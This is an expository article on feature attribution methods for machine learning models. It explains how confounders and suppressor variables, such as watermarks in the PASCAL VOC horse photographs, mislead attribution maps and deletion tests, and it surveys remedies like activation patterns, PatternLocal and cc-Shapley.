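# Testing Feature Attribution Methods with Known Confounders in the Training Data

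## Feature attribution, confounders and suppressors

Feature attribution methods score how much each part of a machine learning model's input mattered to its output. These parts, called features, may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence, or entries such as age and blood pressure in a patient's record. A model $f$ turns an input $x$ with $d$ features into a number, such as a score for the class "horse", and an attribution method returns $d$ numbers $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d$, one for each feature. For a photograph, these scores form a grid of the same shape as the image. Drawing the grid as a picture, with the strongest colours marking the highest scores, gives an attribution map, also called a heatmap or saliency map.

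Developers use such maps largely for quality control. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a radiologist, who would probably trust a model's cancer diagnosis if the map highlighted tissue that looked cancerous, and might dismiss the model if the map highlighted something with no known link to cancer. Similarly, a developer who sees a high score on a watermark infers that the model must be using it. Experimenters can test that inference by building training sets in which they know whether a watermark would help a model predict the label.

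### How the methods compute their scores

Attribution methods differ in what they take "mattered" to mean. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write most of them in a common notation, in which $f(x)$ is the score of one class before its conversion to a probability. The simplest method is the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when one pixel changes slightly:

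$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Many implementations take the absolute value of the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) is an early example of the gradient's use on image classifiers. A gradient describes the model only close to the input, so a pixel can decide the outcome and still score near zero if the class score is flat around the pixel's current value. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, $\phi_i = x_i\,\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$.

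Integrated Gradients deals with flat stretches by adding up gradients along a straight line from a reference input $x'$, often all zeros (a black image), to the actual input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then sum exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$. They also depend on the choice of $x'$, as Sarpong and Commey show with the two-feature model $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. From the reference $(0,0)$ each feature gets ½. From the reference $(1,0)$ the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, although neither the model nor the prediction has changed. (Gradient times input gives 1 and 1, which add up to twice the output.)

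SHAP borrows from game theory the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present and something else, such as reference values, stands in for the rest. The score of feature $i$ is its average contribution over all orders in which the features could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

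An exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, which is infeasible for images, so practical versions approximate it. Gradient SHAP, for instance, averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs. LIME needs less computation. It switches off parts of the input at random, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

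Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network. It starts with the class score and shares it out among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If neuron $i$ sends $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ (its activation times the connection weight) to neuron $j$, and $z_j$ is the sum of everything $j$ receives, the rule in the form given by Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, is

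$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

where $R$ stands for relevance. This version is LRP-ε; the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by numbers near zero, at the price of losing or adding a little relevance on the way. Without it the pixel scores sum to $f(x)$. A second version, LRP-αβ, handles positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by $\alpha$ and $\beta$, commonly 2 and 1:

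$$R_i = \alpha \sum_j \frac{\max(0, z_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0, z_{kj})}\,R_j \;-\; \beta \sum_j \frac{\min(0, z_{ij})}{\sum_k \min(0, z_{kj})}\,R_j$$

Here $k$ runs over all the neurons that feed neuron $j$. The two versions can give quite different maps. Sarpong and Commey also note the known result that LRP-ε, applied throughout a network of ReLU units with no bias terms, is equivalent to gradient times input. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

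Deconvolution, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced as a way to project a network's internal activity back onto pixels, and Guided Backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), resemble the gradient everywhere except at the ReLU units. Write $a$ for the input that a unit received when the network processed the image, and $R$ for the signal that reaches the unit from above on the way back. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets out the rules side by side:

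| Method | Signal that the unit passes down |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $R$ if $a > 0$, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvolution | $R$ if $R > 0$, otherwise 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | $R$ if $a > 0$ and $R > 0$, otherwise 0 |

Neither modified rule yields the true gradient of anything the network computes, as *Striving for Simplicity* itself points out.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. It uses the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, which are small grids showing where in the image particular patterns occur. It weights each feature map by $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the class score with respect to the entries of that map. The attribution map is $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\big)$, enlarged to the size of the image.

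These methods define "mattered" in many different ways, so their explanations can be expected to differ. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. For detecting confounders, it matters more that none of the formulas includes the true label. They use only a model, an input and, in some cases, reference data. Whether a highlighted feature is informative about the label is a separate question that depends on how the data were generated.

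### Two roles for a watermark

Suppose that a photographer specialises in horses and stamps a watermark on every picture. In a collection that includes this photographer's work, the watermark will be more common on horse pictures than on others. The mark does not make an animal a horse, and the horse does not produce the mark; the photographer is behind both. In the notation of causal graphs, where an arrow runs from cause to effect,

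$$X \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y$$

with $C$ the photographer, $X$ the watermark and $Y$ the label. Strictly, the confounder is $C$, an unobserved common cause of a feature and the label. Much of the literature on attribution also gives the name to the feature $X$, and the looser usage is convenient when the photographer is unknown and the watermark is what one can see. Either way $X$ is an informative feature: it has a statistical association with the label, and a model that learns the association will predict better on data of the same kind.

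Association can also arise when one variable causes the other. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) contrasts confounding with cases where a gene raises the risk of a disease ($X \rightarrow Y$) or a disease alters an organ visible in a scan ($Y \rightarrow X$). A model can exploit all three kinds of association equally well, and neither ordinary training nor attribution methods applied afterwards can distinguish them. At best, an attribution map can screen for features that carry information about the label, and someone who knows the field must decide which of them are confounded.

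Now let a picture agency stamp the same translucent mark on half of all its photographs, whatever they show. The watermark now has no association with the label, and knowing that it is there improves nobody's guess. It can still help a model. Where the mark lies across the animal, the brightness of a pixel depends on the animal and on the mark together:

$$Y \rightarrow X_{\text{coll}} \leftarrow X_{\text{supp}}$$

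The pixel under the mark is a collider, a variable with two causes, and the mark is a suppressor. A model that can recognise the mark where it lies on plain background can work out how much the mark has brightened the animal and subtract that amount, which makes the animal easier to detect. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure varies with age for reasons unrelated to the disease, so a good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. Lighting, weather and objects that block the view can also act as suppressors in photographs. Even in simple linear problems, the best possible model must put weight on the suppressor.

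In both examples the model uses the watermark's pixels in its computation, but only the horse photographer's mark serves as evidence for the label "horse". A developer who found the agency's mark in an attribution map and trained the model to ignore it would fix nothing and might make the model less accurate, as Clark and colleagues warn. Even a map that showed perfectly which pixels enter the calculation would not distinguish the two cases.

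### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning is reliance on an association that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. Confounding can lead to shortcut learning, but it doesn't always. Clark and colleagues describe a genetic disposition that causes both the symptoms behind a diagnosis and visible changes in a medical image. A model that predicts the diagnosis from the image exploits a confounded association, but the biology is likely to be the same in other hospitals, so the model may well transfer. An association with the photographer's watermark is less dependable, and the model's accuracy can fall if the photographer leaves the agency, starts photographing dogs, or redesigns the watermark.

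Researchers also call a model's reliance on confounders the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* collects cases from many fields, including medical models influenced by hospital identifiers and scanner properties, image classifiers that exploit background textures, and language models that pick up on patterns in prompts. Such shortcuts are hard to detect from test scores because developers usually draw test images from the same source as the training images. The shortcut therefore works on the test images too, and a model that has learned it scores at least as high as one that has not. This is why a method that could show the shortcut directly is appealing.

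### The watermark in the horse photographs

The best-known success of this kind involves PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. Bach and colleagues applied LRP to two classifiers for it in 2015, and many of the same researchers extended the analysis in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which became a standard reference. One of the two classifiers was a Fisher vector model, an older design that computes statistics on small patches of the image and passes them to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network. They scored almost the same on horses, with average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the network.

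The network's relevance map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's map highlighted the lower left corner, where the researchers found a photographer's watermark. The Fisher vector model's relevance was also concentrated there when averaged over many horse pictures. About one in five horse pictures had such a watermark, which users of the benchmark had overlooked for years.

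The researchers then checked the model without relying on LRP. When they edited the watermark out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer classified it as a horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model's prediction changed from car to horse. These reliance checks are convincing evidence that the Fisher vector model had learned the shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues give a plausible reason. The Fisher vector model divides each image into areas and keeps separate features for each, which makes an artifact in a fixed corner easy to pick up, whereas the network benefited from earlier training on a much larger and more varied collection of images.

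But the checks are evidence about the model, and people have taken the episode as evidence about LRP. For that, it is not enough that the map highlighted a watermark on which the model relied. One also has to know how often the map would highlight the watermark if the model did not rely on it. Bayes' rule makes the dependence explicit. Let $U$ mean that the model uses the watermark and $M$ that the map highlights it:

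$$\frac{P(U \mid M)}{P(\text{not } U \mid M)} = \frac{P(M \mid U)}{P(M \mid \text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)}$$

If a bright mark with sharp edges is highlighted in nine maps out of ten, whatever the model has learned, then the ratio $P(M \mid U) / P(M \mid \text{not } U)$ is 1, and seeing the watermark in the map should not change one's opinion of the model. In the horse case, the model used the watermark ($U$) and the map highlighted it ($M$). That example provides very little evidence about $P(M \mid \text{not } U)$, the probability that the map highlights the watermark when the model does not use it.

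The neural network provides some evidence that LRP does not highlight every conspicuous mark in every model, because the network did not use the watermark and its map did not highlight it. But the two models differed in almost every other way too. The network had a different architecture, was pretrained on ImageNet, and was then trained on the 2012 edition of the PASCAL benchmark instead of the 2007 one. The LRP rules also differed. The researchers used LRP-αβ for the network, and LRP-ε for the Fisher vector model with a further rule that spreads relevance evenly over each patch. Any of these differences could have changed the map. Cutting out the watermark did make the relevance in the corner vanish, but a method that merely responded to visible structure would have behaved the same way, because the cut removed that structure along with the information.

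The missing comparison also matters for a later result. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a VGG16, a standard deep image classifier, trained on the same PASCAL data. In a horse picture, the watermark received high relevance even in a deliberately cautious version of the LRP map, which the paper treats as confirmation of the Clever Hans effect in that network. That may be right, but the earlier deep network had ignored the watermark. The map alone cannot show whether the VGG16 learned a shortcut that the earlier network did not, or whether the map highlighted the watermark because it is easy to see.

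LRP still helped with the benchmark by leading people to look at a corner of the picture that they had neglected. A tool that raises false alarms can be worth having if someone follows up each alarm with a reliance check. The stronger and more common claim is that the map reveals what the model has learned, so that an artifact is highlighted because the model learned to use it. Testing this requires models of the same type, with the same attribution rule and test pictures, that differ only in whether the watermark helped predict the label in their training data. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained no such counterpart to their Fisher vector model, but Clark and colleagues have since made the comparison for convolutional networks, using confounded, balanced and clean training sets.

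## What theory says about importance given to suppressors

An attribution method may highlight a watermark like the picture agency's, which helps the model but has no association with the label. For linear models, one can calculate exactly when this happens. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) does so for a problem with two features. It builds on an example from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), which used it to warn brain researchers against reading a classifier's weights as a map of brain activity.

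### A large weight on pure noise

Let the label $z$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the two features be

$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2$$

The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are Gaussian with mean zero, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and correlation $c$, and neither depends on the label. Feature 1 is informative, but feature 2 has the same distribution in both classes, so a classifier that uses only feature 2 can do no better than guessing. In the brain research version, one electrode picks up the signal of interest and the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat.

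Because the two noises correlate, $x_2$ helps to estimate the noise in $x_1$. The best estimate of $\eta_1$ is $(c s_1/s_2)\,x_2$, and subtracting it from $x_1$ gives

$$x_1 - c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2 = z + \text{noise of variance } s_1^2(1-c^2)$$

No classifier can do better than to take the sign of this expression. The general formula for two Gaussian classes with the same noise covariance $\Sigma$ and class means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ leads to the same weights:

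$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-) = \begin{pmatrix} s_1^2 & c s_1 s_2 \\ c s_1 s_2 & s_2^2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} s_2^2 \\ -c s_1 s_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and $c = 0.8$, the ratio is about $-1.01$, so the uninformative feature gets about as much weight, in absolute value, as the informative one. Using both features raises classification accuracy from 86.8% with $x_1$ alone to 96.9%.

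The suppressor can have the larger weight. With variances of 1 and 0.15 and $c = -0.8$, its weight is about twice that of the informative feature. In a similar example in the 2013 paper, the optimal weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, the second 0.04, and the weighted combination 0.92. Keeping only the features with the largest weights therefore does not protect against suppressors.

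### What the methods return for this classifier

The optimal classifier for the first set of numbers is $f(x) = x_1 - 1.01\,x_2$. Its gradient is the weight vector $(1, -1.01)$ for every input. Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation return the same vector because a linear model has no ReLU units. Wilming and colleagues cite a theorem showing that LIME's coefficients are approximately proportional to the gradient when LIME perturbs the features independently.

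LRP (with $\epsilon = 0$) reduces to gradient times input, $w_i x_i$. Integrated Gradients gives $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, because the gradient is constant along the path. (Wilming and colleagues mistakenly print an expression with squared inputs, but their conclusion that the suppressor gets a non-zero score holds.) Deep Taylor Decomposition, a generalisation of LRP, approximates each layer by a linear function around a chosen root point $x^0$. In a linear model, it gives each feature a share of the output proportional to $w_i(x_i - x^0_i)$, which is $w_i x_i$ when the root point is zero.

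For SHAP, the result depends on what stands in for the missing features. The *interventional* version draws their values from the data without regard to the features that are present. For a linear model this gives $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, which is $w_i x_i$ here because both features have mean zero. The *observational* version uses the values one would expect given the features that are present. With two features there are two orders of arrival:

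1. If $x_2$ arrives first, the expected output given $x_2$ is zero. The noise that $x_2$ predicts in $x_1$ exactly cancels the term that the classifier subtracts, so $x_2$ contributes nothing.
2. If $x_2$ arrives after $x_1$, it changes the expected output by $w_2\,(x_2 - \mathbb{E}[x_2 \mid x_1])$.

The Shapley value is the average of the two:

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_2\,\big(x_2 - \mathbb{E}[x_2 \mid x_1]\big)$$

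This is a shorter form of the expression that Wilming and colleagues derive. It is zero only when $x_2$ equals its expected value given $x_1$. The scores for the input $x_1 = 1.5$, $x_2 = 0.6$ are as follows.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ (informative) | Score of $x_2$ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient; LIME up to a constant factor | 1.00 | −1.01 |
| Gradient times input, LRP, Integrated Gradients from zero, interventional SHAP | 1.50 | −0.61 |
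| Observational SHAP | 1.02 | −0.13 |

A negative score does little to identify a suppressor. Genuine evidence against a class also gets a negative score, a suppressor's score becomes positive when $x_2$ is negative, and many attribution maps show only absolute values.

These counterexamples prove that the methods cannot guarantee zero importance for an uninformative feature, even in a very simple problem. They do not establish how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier simulation study, describes the size of the effect as hard to estimate and likely to differ considerably between fields.

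### Activation patterns

The remedy that Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues propose starts from a distinction between two kinds of model. A backward model computes the label from the data, as a classifier does. A forward model describes how the signal enters the data:

$$x = a\,s + \varepsilon$$

Here $s$ is the signal, $\varepsilon$ is noise, and the activation pattern $a$ is a vector that gives the strength of the signal in each feature. A brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient needs a good backward model because accuracy matters most, but a surgeon who wants to know which tissue supports a function needs the forward model. Mistaking the classifier's weights for $a$ could lead the surgeon to cut in the wrong place.

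For a linear model with output $f(x) = w^\top x$, one can recover the pattern by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, f(x))}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

Each entry is the slope one gets by regressing a feature on the model's output. In the example, the covariance of the suppressor with the output is

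$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_2, f(x)) = \underbrace{c s_1 s_2}_{\text{through } x_1} - \underbrace{c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\, s_2^2}_{\text{through } x_2} = 0$$

For the informative feature, the covariance is $1 + s_1^2(1-c^2) = 1.288$, which is also the variance of the output, so the pattern is exactly $(1, 0)$. Wilming and colleagues leave the variance of the signal out of the first entry, which does not affect the zero in the second. The result holds for any number of features. Since $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, multiplying $w$ by the covariance $\Sigma$ gives a vector proportional to $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, which is zero for any feature whose average is the same in both classes.

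Wilming and colleagues find a few other methods that give the suppressor zero importance. One is the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM), which measures how much the expected output varies with a single feature. These methods use the covariances in the data, whereas gradients and LRP use only the model and the input. But observational SHAP also uses the covariances and still gives the suppressor nonzero importance, so using them is not sufficient.

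The zero also depends on the model having learned to subtract the noise correctly. Suppose that heavy regularisation, a penalty on large weights, has produced a classifier that ignores the suppressor, $f(x) = x_1$. The output still contains noise that correlates with $x_2$, so $\mathrm{Cov}(x_2, f(x)) = c s_1 s_2 \approx 0.51$, and the activation pattern gives importance to a feature that the model does not use and that has no association with the label. Activation patterns show which features the model's output varies with, and these are the informative features only if the model is close to the optimum.

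### Beyond linear models

Generalised additive models are the simplest step up from linear ones. They replace each weight by a curve, the shape function $f_i$, and add up the results:

$$g\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]\big) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

The link function $g$ converts a probability to an unbounded scale. Some versions also include functions of two features. Analysts like these models because they can plot each curve and see how a feature such as age affects the predicted risk. Zhang and Martinelli (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, urge caution because very different sets of curves can describe the same model. Even when the curves are unique, suppressors make them misleading. The classifier above is an additive model in which the curve for $x_2$ is a steep falling line, and an analyst would conclude from it that high values of $x_2$ are evidence against the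 class.

Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extend activation patterns to this family. Their method, PatternGAM, measures the covariance of each curve, instead of each raw feature, with the output:

$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(f_i(x_i),\, g(\hat{y})\big)}{\mathrm{Var}\big(g(\hat{y})\big)}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction. A curve can have any scale, which makes these numbers hard to compare, so the method also fits a logistic regression with one curve at a time as its only input and redraws the curve with the fitted slope. The curve of a pure suppressor becomes flat. A companion method, PatternQLR, covers polynomial models.

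When applied to MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records, PatternGAM separated several roles that a feature can play in predicting death. In slides from March 2026, *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) shows a classical suppressor, which is uninformative about mortality; a feature that predicts mortality by itself but that the full model does not use; and a "negative suppressor", which is somewhat informative but used by the model in the opposite direction.

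The two-feature example can also produce a negative suppressor. Let $x_2 = 0.1z + \eta_2$, so that high values of $x_2$ are weak evidence for the class. The optimal ratio of the weights barely changes, from $-1.01$ to $-0.95$, because $x_2$ is still mainly useful for removing noise. The gradient for $x_2$ therefore has the wrong sign for its association with the class, while the activation pattern, proportional to $(1, 0.1)$, has the right one. Real features are rarely exactly independent of the label, so this mixed case may well be more common than a suppressor that is independent of it.

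For deep networks, an early attempt was to choose a better root point in Deep Taylor Decomposition. If the root point is an estimate of the noise in the input, the score of feature $i$ in a linear model becomes $w_i a_i$, which is zero for a suppressor. PatternAttribution, a method from 2018, applies this idea layer by layer. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, note that it has done poorly on non-linear problems with suppressors. Their own method, PatternLocal, works with any model:

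1. Fit a linear approximation $w$ to the model around the input of interest, as LIME does.
2. Take real training examples and weight them by their closeness to that input.
3. Compute the approximation's output $\tilde{y} = w^\top x$ for each example.
4. Regress the features on $\tilde{y}$, which gives the local pattern $a = \mathrm{Cov}(x, \tilde{y})/\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y})$.

The regression predicts the approximation's output instead of the true label, because predicting the label would explain the task rather than the model.

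Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem in which the label is the sign of a product, $y = \mathrm{sign}(s_1 s_2)$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are now two independent signals. The features are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, with $d$ an independent disturbance. The optimal classifier takes the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. The gradient of this product is $(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1 - s_2)$, so the suppressor $x_3$ nearly always gets a non-zero score, often as large as the others. For the local pattern, writing $\sigma_d^2$ for the variance of $d$,

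$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_3, \tilde{y}) = \sigma_d^2\,(w_1 - w_2 + w_3) = \sigma_d^2\,(s_2 - s_1 + s_1 - s_2) = 0$$

This calculation assumes that the covariances near the input equal those in the whole dataset, which is a good approximation if the neighbourhood is wide. In a very narrow neighbourhood, closeness to the input restricts every feature equally, so the local covariance matrix approaches a multiple of the identity and the pattern turns back into $w$, including its weight on the suppressor. Rejecting suppressors therefore requires giving up some locality. In a simulation with 2,500 samples, the score of $x_3$ was close to zero, so this compromise can work.

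PatternLocal also did better than the usual attribution methods in most benchmark tests with known informative features. It needs representative training data in which the same position means roughly the same thing from one example to the next. Brain scans come close to meeting this requirement, but the PatternLocal paper expects difficulties with natural photographs, where people most often look for watermarks.

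### The statistical association property

All these remedies presuppose that a suppressor ought to get no importance. Wilming and colleagues turn this into a formal requirement, and Haufe and colleagues (in the 2026 paper on formalization) call it the statistical association property. An attribution method has the property if

$$\phi_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \text{ and } y \text{ are statistically dependent}$$

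The requirement is that a method give importance only to informative features. It may still give zero to an informative feature, for instance because the model does not use it. The argument for the requirement is that people assume a highlighted feature is informative, an assumption that *Scrutinizing XAI* first spelled out. The requirement seems hard to avoid when the goal is to detect confounders, because a map that also highlights suppressors cannot distinguish a confounder, such as the horse photographer's mark, from a suppressor, such as the picture agency's mark.

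A method can meet the requirement and still be useless for this purpose. For example, a method could meet it by computing each feature's correlation with the label without using the model. That method would have highlighted the watermark for both PASCAL horse classifiers, including the deep network that did not use it.

A deeper problem is that some features are informative only together. For example, if the label is whether two fair coin tosses differ, each toss alone is independent of the label. A strict reading of the statistical association property therefore forbids giving importance to either toss, even though the two together determine the label. Martin and Haufe (2026) accordingly conclude in *cc-Shapley* that importance measures based on one feature at a time are insufficient.

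Statistics alone cannot fix the definition, as a variation on the coin example shows. Let the label be a secret bit, $x_1$ a random key, and $x_2$ the encrypted bit, which equals the secret bit if the key is 0 and its opposite if the key is 1. The key is a suppressor because it is unrelated to the secret bit and only helps to unscramble $x_2$. Yet these three bits have the same joint distribution as the two coins and their label, so no amount of data could distinguish the two cases. They differ in what causes what, since the coins determine the label, whereas the secret bit and the key determine the encrypted bit.

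Martin and Haufe therefore bring in causal knowledge. They use the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate intake (mean 60, standard deviation 25), $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and $U$ is noise with standard deviation 10. Breakfast has no association with diabetes, but a sensible doctor takes it into account. By this formula, a reading of 130 means a 99% probability of diabetes if $C$ was 20, 21% if it was 60, and less than 0.1% if it was 100. Observational Shapley values reflect this by giving a large breakfast negative importance, which one could easily misread as a health benefit.

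Ordinary Shapley values for such data add up terms of the form $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, S] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S]$, the change in the expected label when one learns $X_j$ in addition to the features in $S$. The modified version, cc-Shapley, uses

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, \mathrm{do}(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S)]$$

where $\mathrm{do}(S)$ means setting the features in $S$ by hand and so cutting them off from their usual causes. If someone sets the glucose reading by hand, breakfast can no longer explain it away, and the importance of breakfast is zero. With the two coins, setting one by hand leaves the other's influence on the label intact, so both keep their importance. On real data, the March 2026 slides show that the ordinary values associate a high body mass index with a lower risk of diabetes, and that cc-Shapley reverses the sign.

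The definition requires someone to supply the causal graph. This is feasible for a handful of medical variables, but nobody has such a graph for the pixels of a photograph. The definition also refers to the label itself, so it describes how the features relate to the label in the data and would not reveal a peculiarity of a particular trained model.

### True to the model or true to the data

Many researchers would disagree that a suppressor should get zero importance. The classifier $x_1 - 1.01\,x_2$ uses $x_2$, since changing $x_2$ changes the output. On this view, an attribution method that gives $x_2$ zero importance misdescribes the model, and users are at fault if they read more into the attribution map than it contains.

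A closely related dispute takes its name from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which compares interventional and observational Shapley values. Interventional values satisfy the Dummy axiom, which requires zero importance for any feature that the model's formula ignores, but observational values do not. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from four features, which did not include body mass index. Body mass index still received observational importance because it correlates with waist circumference and other features the model used.

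Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational scores should depend on the application, and they support each with one experiment. In the first, loan applicants learn which features to change to lower their predicted risk of default. Setting features to their average in the order of the interventional scores lowered the predicted risk much faster than using the order of the observational scores. In the second, the researchers simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes whose activity had been measured in leukaemia patients. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread the credit over the group.

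They add that being true to the model is best for most applications of explainable AI. The loan experiment gives this little support because its result was almost guaranteed. In a linear model, the interventional score of a feature is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects more generally that the preference abstracts the model from the setting in which people use it, which makes the model's effects on real populations harder to assess. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as controversial.

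Neither version helps much with suppressors, since both gave $x_2$ a non-zero score in the table above. Being true to the data, in the sense of Chen and colleagues, means respecting the correlations among the features, and a suppressor is useful because of such a correlation. The statistical association property instead requires a correlation with the label.

The word "use" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the output changes when a feature's value is edited, or that the output depends on what the feature measures. In the extreme case, $x_1 = z + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $d$ is the heartbeat and the optimal classifier is $x_1 - x_2 = z$. Editing $x_2$ alone changes the output, but a faster heartbeat in the patient changes both features equally and leaves the output unchanged. The model uses the number $x_2$ so that its output does not depend on the heartbeat. Haufe and colleagues (2026)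 apply the same reasoning to hiring. A model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex may be exploiting it or removing its influence from another feature, and a regulator would want to know which.

The two camps agree on the calculations, and each is right for some purposes. A developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs to know everything that enters the formula, including suppressors. Someone looking for confounders also needs to know whether the feature is informative, which a map faithful to the model cannot establish. A balanced watermark may appear in such a map because the model has learned to subtract it, in which case the method has not made an error.

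### Why deletion tests reward suppressors

Deletion tests are the most popular way of checking attributions when nobody knows the correct answer. They remove features with high scores and measure how much accuracy the model loses. A large loss counts as evidence that the attribution was faithful. Pixel flipping overwrites the pixels without changing the model, while ROAR (remove and retrain) trains a new model on the altered data. Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values among the examples instead of deleting them.

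In the two-feature example, deleting the suppressor $x_2$ lowers accuracy from 96.9% to 86.8%, because the model can no longer cancel the noise in $x_1$. Retraining doesn't help, because 86.8% is the best accuracy possible with $x_1$ alone. Shuffling the values of $x_2$ lowers accuracy further, to 80.9%, because the model then subtracts the wrong noise. Wilming and colleagues show that, with the weights scaled so that $w_1 = 1$, deletion increases the squared error by $c^2 s_1^2$ and shuffling increases it by $2c^2 s_1^2$. Both increases are above zero whenever the noises correlate. Judged by either procedure, a method that correctly identified $x_2$ as uninformative would seem to have missed an important feature.

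The suppressor can outrank an informative feature. If we add a third feature, $x_3 = z + \eta_3$, whose noise is independent of the others and has variance 4, it classifies 69% of cases correctly by itself. The optimal classifier for all three features reaches 97.3%. Deleting $x_3$ reduces this to 96.9%, and deleting the suppressor reduces it to 88.2% (89.0% with retraining). Judging attributions by the accuracy lost when each feature is deleted separately therefore gives the best score to a map that ranks the suppressor, which is pure noise, above the informative $x_3$.

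The order of deletion matters, though. Once $x_1$ is deleted, the suppressor $x_2$ has nothing to correct and only adds noise. Without retraining, the model's accuracy is 54% with $x_2$ and $x_3$, and rises to 69% when $x_2$ is also deleted. A test that deletes features cumulatively, starting with $x_1$, would therefore penalise a map that ranked the suppressor second. In an image, however, the informative feature is usually spread over many pixels, so deleting some suppressor pixels early leaves many informative pixels uncorrected, and accuracy will tend to fall.

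Deletion tests measure how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. As Haufe and colleagues (2026) point out, they share a flaw with the attribution methods they are supposed to check: they can credit suppressors, which improve accuracy without being informative themselves. Shapley values are also built on removing features. A good result in a deletion test is therefore no evidence that the highlighted features are informative. Testing that requires data in which the informative features are known from the start.

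## Tests on synthetic data where the informative features are known

The surest way to know which features are informative is to generate the data from known equations. For each of thousands of images, experimenters draw a label at random, choose which pixels will depend on the label, and add noise. These pixels form the reference mask. The experimenters then train a model on the images, apply attribution methods to it, and measure how much of the attributed importance falls inside the mask.

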